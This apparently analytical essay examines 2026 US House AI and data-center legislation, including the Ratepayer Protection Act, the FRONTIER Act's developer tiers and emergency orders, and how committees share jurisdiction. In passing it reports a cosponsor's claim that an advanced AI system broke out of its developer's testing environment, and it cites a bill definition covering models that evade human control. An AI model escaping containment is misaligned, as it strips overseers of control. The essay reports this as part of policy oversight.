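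Suppose a utility spends $200 million on a power line for a new data center. Without the bill's standard, the regulator might let the utility spread part of the cost across all its customers. With it, the data center would pay the full $200 million, and the guarantee would protect other customers if the company abandoned the project. But the regulator could reject the standard, because the bill would only require each state to start considering it within a year and finish within two.

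The committee approved the bill 52 to 0 on July 21, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). Committee leaders had first narrowed the bill from covering all large electricity users to covering only data centers. The steel industry then dropped its opposition, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, objected that customers could still pay for other industries' growth. The objection has merit, since a new power line costs other customers the same whether it serves a data center or a steel mill.

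At the same markup the committee approved five other bills on the power grid, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands* (2026). One would have the Energy Department assess how AI could help run the grid, including by speeding up the studies that large users need before they can connect. The next day Guthrie released a draft that combined 19 energy bills into one package.

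The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3 on September 16. All three opponents were progressive Democrats. Guthrie had pushed for the vote behind the scenes, and Republicans in close races had pressed their leaders to hold it. Pallone voted for the bill but called it "imperfect" and "only the beginning" (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*).

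Senate Democrats then stopped the bill. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, blocked an attempt to pass it without a recorded vote. On September 30 a motion to take it up failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 it needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats supported the motion. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said Democrats wanted to make payment mandatory. John Thune, the Republican leader, accused them of denying his party a win before the election.

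Schumer's criticism of the bill was largely correct. Ohio and several other states already had special rates for large electricity users or were working on them. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" that trend (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). The bill could still have helped in states that had not considered the issue, because it would have required regulators there to examine it by a deadline.

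The bill also shows that Guthrie's view of state power depends on the subject. Evans defended the bill by saying it "does not impose a federal mandate" on the states. A year earlier, Guthrie had asked Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for a decade.

### Pallone's plans for 2027

On June 24, 2026, Pallone called for a national moratorium on AI data centers until the government could ensure that they did not harm air or water or raise power bills. He attributed the decision to opposition in his New Jersey district, where he said half a dozen towns had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected major projects.

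A month later he described the moratorium as a fallback. Siegel (2026) reports in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that Pallone plans to begin with "federal guardrails" if he becomes chair: pollution rules, standards for where companies can build, and protections for electricity customers. If Congress cannot agree on them, he said, "the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real." In July, New York instead paused new permits first, while it worked out its rules.

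Pallone had already sent his staff to question Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and other companies about their data centers' energy use, environmental effects and dealings with local communities. As ranking member he depended on the companies' cooperation, but a chair can seek subpoenas for the same information. The answers could help him decide how strict the federal rules should be.

His own party may limit how far he can go. Castor, his ally on the ratepayer bill, opposed a moratorium, saying, "I don't think you can say, 'We're going to just stop everything now.'" Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in the summer that he had not taken a position in favor of one. Schumer told union leaders that Senate Democrats had not said "Don't build data centers."

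Pressure for a moratorium grew after the election. On November 17, current and incoming House members called for one, including Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debates. They support a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt construction until Congress "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence," according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Rules on pollution, water and electricity costs might satisfy Pallone, but the Sanders bill would keep the halt in place until Congress also passed a law on AI itself.

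Guthrie was still firmly opposed to a pause on November 18, Patteson and Merino (2026) reported in *Daily on Energy*. A pause would also need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, so it is unlikely to become law before 2029. A requirement that data centers pay their own grid costs is more likely to pass. Heinrich has already introduced one, Schumer supports the idea, and Trump's pledge rests on the same principle. Pallone would have to persuade Republicans to turn a standard that states may reject into one that companies must follow.

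## Overlap with the Science and Judiciary committees

Energy and Commerce shares jurisdiction over AI with two other House committees, Science, Space, and Technology, chaired by Brian Babin of Texas, and Judiciary, chaired by Jim Jordan of Ohio. All three have an interest in the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill on the most capable AI models. The House referred the bill first to Energy and Commerce and additionally to Science.

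### The three claims to AI

House Rule X gives the Science Committee scientific research and development, the National Science Foundation and NIST, and with NIST comes CAISI. The same rule gives the Judiciary Committee the courts, civil liberties, criminal law, copyright and antitrust. On most AI issues, each committee can write part of the law:

| AI issue | Energy and Commerce | Science | Judiciary |
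|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Duties on developers | Testing methods; CAISI | Criminal penalties; court review |
| Safety incidents | Mandatory company reports | A NIST database of AI flaws | Lawsuits by injured people |
| Training data | Privacy | Guidelines for federal datasets | Copyright |
| Data centers | Electricity rates | Measurement of energy and water use | Lawsuits over permits |
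| Market power | Oversight of the FTC | Shared computing for researchers | Antitrust law |

Energy and Commerce has the best claim to lead on rules for AI companies, because no other committee has general authority over interstate business. That authority covers AI, but it also covers almost everything else, so it does not show that the committee has the relevant expertise. The FTC, the main consumer protection agency the committee oversees, does not specialize in testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

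The Science Committee's claim rests on that expertise. The committee also originated the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which gives it a claim to later amendments of that law. But NIST mostly writes voluntary standards, and the committee has little experience making companies obey rules.

The best argument for letting Judiciary lead on AI is that lawsuits could change developers' behavior more than any regulator could. If courts made a company pay damages whenever its model helped a criminal, the company would have a strong reason to prevent that help. However, Judiciary can also claim the parts of banking or farming bills that deal with crimes and lawsuits, so its role in those areas is a good reason to give it part of an AI bill but only a weak reason to let it lead.

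*Turf Wars* (1997), by the political scientist David King, explains how such contests usually end. King distinguishes the jurisdiction written into House rules from "common law" jurisdiction, which committees acquire through referrals. When the rules don't cover a new issue, members draft bills so that they will be referred to their own committees, and the Parliamentarian's referral decisions become precedents. Later rule changes mostly confirm those precedents. If King is right, the referral of the first major AI bills matters even if none of them passes.

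### How the FRONTIER Act would work

Jay Obernolte, who sits on both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on July 23, 2026. He introduced it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on Energy and Commerce.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) addresses catastrophic risks and leaves everyday harms, such as biased hiring software, to other laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers three routes to such harm: helping someone develop or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and evading human control.

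A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's tier depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and the developer has the duties of that tier and every tier below it.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents |
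| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessment |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is a serious weakness, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model could eventually fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

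The annual audit would check whether a company follows its own framework, while the ongoing assessment would judge whether the company's measures are adequate. If a framework promises to test every model with twenty questions about making pathogens, the auditor would check that the company asked them, and the verification organization would judge whether twenty are enough. The verification organization would report to the government at least every six months. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so it could accept more risk from a very useful model than from a less useful one.

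The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. If the incident threatened someone's life, the developer would have 24 hours to alert law enforcement. Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said at the bill's introduction that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors," according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill would only partly achieve this, because the Commerce Department and interested state attorneys general would see the reports, but Congress would get only anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2028.

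The strongest power in the bill is the emergency order. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend its development, its release or the company's own use of it. The process would have several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. It lasts up to 45 days.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
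3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and may renew it only after a new finding of imminent risk.
4. The company can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Apart from constitutional claims, it cannot go to court earlier.

Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring ten years in prison. Most other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan has called the current federal approach "ad hoc, opaque and blunt," as Whitford (2026) reports in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

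In return for these duties, states could not impose their own rules on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the main state laws targeted are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

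### Which committee gets which part

The House referred the bill to Energy and Commerce first and to Science in addition, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As usual, it did not specify which sections each committee may amend. Judging by Rule X, Energy and Commerce would probably get the sections on developers' duties, emergency orders and the preemption of state law. Science has a good claim to the technical requirements for safety frameworks and the methods for assessing models.

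The bill's official title probably helped Energy and Commerce in the referral. It describes federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce," which closely matches the committee's broadest entry in Rule X. The drafters repeated the phrase in the definitions, even for the organizations that would verify developers' work. They may have used it because Congress's constitutional power to regulate business also depends on interstate and foreign commerce, but it would have been useful for the referral too. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the bill as the "Commerce-focused portions" of an earlier draft.

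The Commerce Secretary's role explains less, because NIST is also part of the Commerce Department but falls under the Science Committee's jurisdiction. It probably mattered more that the Secretary would be regulating private companies. The bill also never mentions NIST or CAISI, which made it easier to treat as a commerce bill with some technical content.

Judiciary's absence from the referral is harder to explain. The bill creates a crime, limits which courts can hear a challenge, and protects verification organizations from most lawsuits, all of which are central to Judiciary's work. The SECURE Data Act, by contrast, went to Judiciary as well. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Secretary to notify Judiciary of every emergency order, so its drafters evidently expected the committee to take an interest. Science, which did receive the bill, would get no such notice. Judiciary could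 still ask for a referral after Energy and Commerce reports the bill.

Energy and Commerce is not the primary committee for every broad AI bill. In April 2026, the House referred H.R. 8516, the American Leadership in AI Act, to Science as the primary committee and to Energy and Commerce as one of several additional committees, according to the bill tracker Legilist. By King's reasoning, both committees now have a precedent to cite, and which one fits better will depend on the wording of the next bill.

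### The June draft and the November revisions

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The much broader draft also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A bill with all those parts would have given more committees a claim to jurisdiction and more chairs a chance to delay it. Narrowing the bill shortened its path through the House, though the sponsors publicly attributed the changes to feedback.

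The two versions also differ on state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, Roll Call reported. The July bill's preemption is narrower but has no end date. It covers only rules connected to catastrophic risk, so the California law would probably survive.

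The preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors, so California could lose its safety rules months before the federal ones took effect. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," but expected its passage to be "a pretty heavy lift." Trahan's office collected both comments, so they are not a balanced sample of opinion.

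On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions would keep stronger state laws, making the federal standard a floor instead of a ceiling. This would solve the timing problem and protect states that want to go further, but it would also remove much of what developers and Republicans stood to gain. Obernolte had said the July bill would give developers "clear rules of the road," and his joint announcement with Trahan promised to prevent a patchwork of state regulations. A floor would allow that patchwork to continue, so the new version may be harder to pass in the Senate, where Democrats will need Republican votes.

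### CAISI and lawsuits over data centers

Bills on CAISI are the clearest example of the Science Committee's authority. No law establishes CAISI, so an administration could close it or change its purpose. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish it in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, and it was referred only to the Science Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). One likely reason is that it amends the 2020 law that originated in the Science Committee. The bill would also direct the center to measure the risks of AI systems, but it would not order companies to reduce them.

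The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week later. The measure would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, compared with up to $10 million provided by Congress for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Babin said he wanted a higher figure. Even $20 million is small compared with the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which is $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

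The two bills would work better together. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the July text for doing little to set up the office that would run the system. The criticism is fair because the text creates the Under Secretary in a definition and provides no general budget, only fees to cover the cost of registering developers. CAISI already has a budget and experience in evaluating models, but it has no power to make a company cooperate. If the sponsors gave CAISI a formal role in the FRONTIER Act, the office would have expert help from the start. That would also strengthen the Science Committee's claim to the bill and might slow its passage.

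A bill from Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, would let permits for AI data centers stay in force while opponents challenge the environmental reviews in court. Judiciary has jurisdiction over limits on lawsuits, while Energy and Commerce handles the electricity that data centers use. A bill that covered both subjects would probably go to both committees.

Judiciary planned to mark up Baumgartner's bill in late March 2026 but postponed it at the last minute. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican on the committee, had announced he would vote no because "no industry deserves special treatment under the law." He said afterward that other Republicans had also been uncomfortable. A person familiar with the committee's thinking cited only "procedural reasons" for the delay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican AI push hits internal resistance over data centers* (2026). The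 known objections came from within Judiciary and were about the policy, not about Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction.

### Progress after the joint statement

Days before that postponement, the three chairs had promised to work together. On March 20 the White House released a national AI framework with recommendations for Congress. Guthrie, Jordan and Babin joined Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise in calling it a "roadmap," according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). They said Congress had to act and that they wanted a national framework with support from both parties, but did not say which committee would write it.

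The Science Committee acted first, approving ten AI bills on June 25, including the one on CAISI. Most would have NIST or the National Science Foundation produce guidance, standards or training programs, so they avoided the disputes over preemption and penalties that slow Energy and Commerce. Under two of the bills, NIST would build a database of AI flaws, modeled on its database of software vulnerabilities, and write guidance on how developers should document their models. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report incidents and publish information about new models, so the two committees are already legislating on the same problems by different means.

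Zoe Lofgren of California, the Science Committee's senior Democrat, complained that Republicans had voted down some Democratic priorities in the committee's markup and kept others from consideration, according to the congressional news service Legis1. Her complaint was about the majority's control of the agenda, not a dispute between committees.

House committees approved eleven AI bills between the start of summer and mid-September, but none had reached the floor by then, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Science Committee's ten bills almost certainly make up most of that total. The eleventh probably came from Energy and Commerce. Candidates include its July bill on using AI to run the power grid and the AI for Secure Networks Act, which was on the agenda for a September 1 markup, according to *Markup of 6 Bills, Subcommittee on Communications and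 Technology* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026).

Guthrie sounded optimistic about a broader law on July 1, when he said that Congress needed an AI framework before the end of the year and that a recent bipartisan House proposal, apparently the June draft, could be a good starting point (Whitford, 2026, *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*). But neither he nor Pallone was among the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, and by early September the bill had not moved since its referral.

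The sponsors publicly pressed for action. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a September markup and for new language on containing AI systems, after a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take up the bill on September 1. The committee approved five telecommunications bills on September 16 (Neenan, 2026, *House Commerce Committee Clears Five Telecom Bills*). The House then left Washington until after the midterm elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

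The shared referral does not explain this delay. As the primary committee, Energy and Commerce could have marked up its part without waiting for Science, and Guthrie controlled the calendar. The chairs' joint statement may have helped prevent open disputes over jurisdiction, but it set no deadlines.

Democrats can divide the work before they take control through the House Democratic Commission on AI, which Hakeem Jeffries set up in December 2025. Pallone and Lofgren are both ex officio co-chairs. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, another co-chair, cosponsored the CAISI bill. If they agree on who writes which part of an AI law, they can draft the bill so that it is referred to the committees they want.
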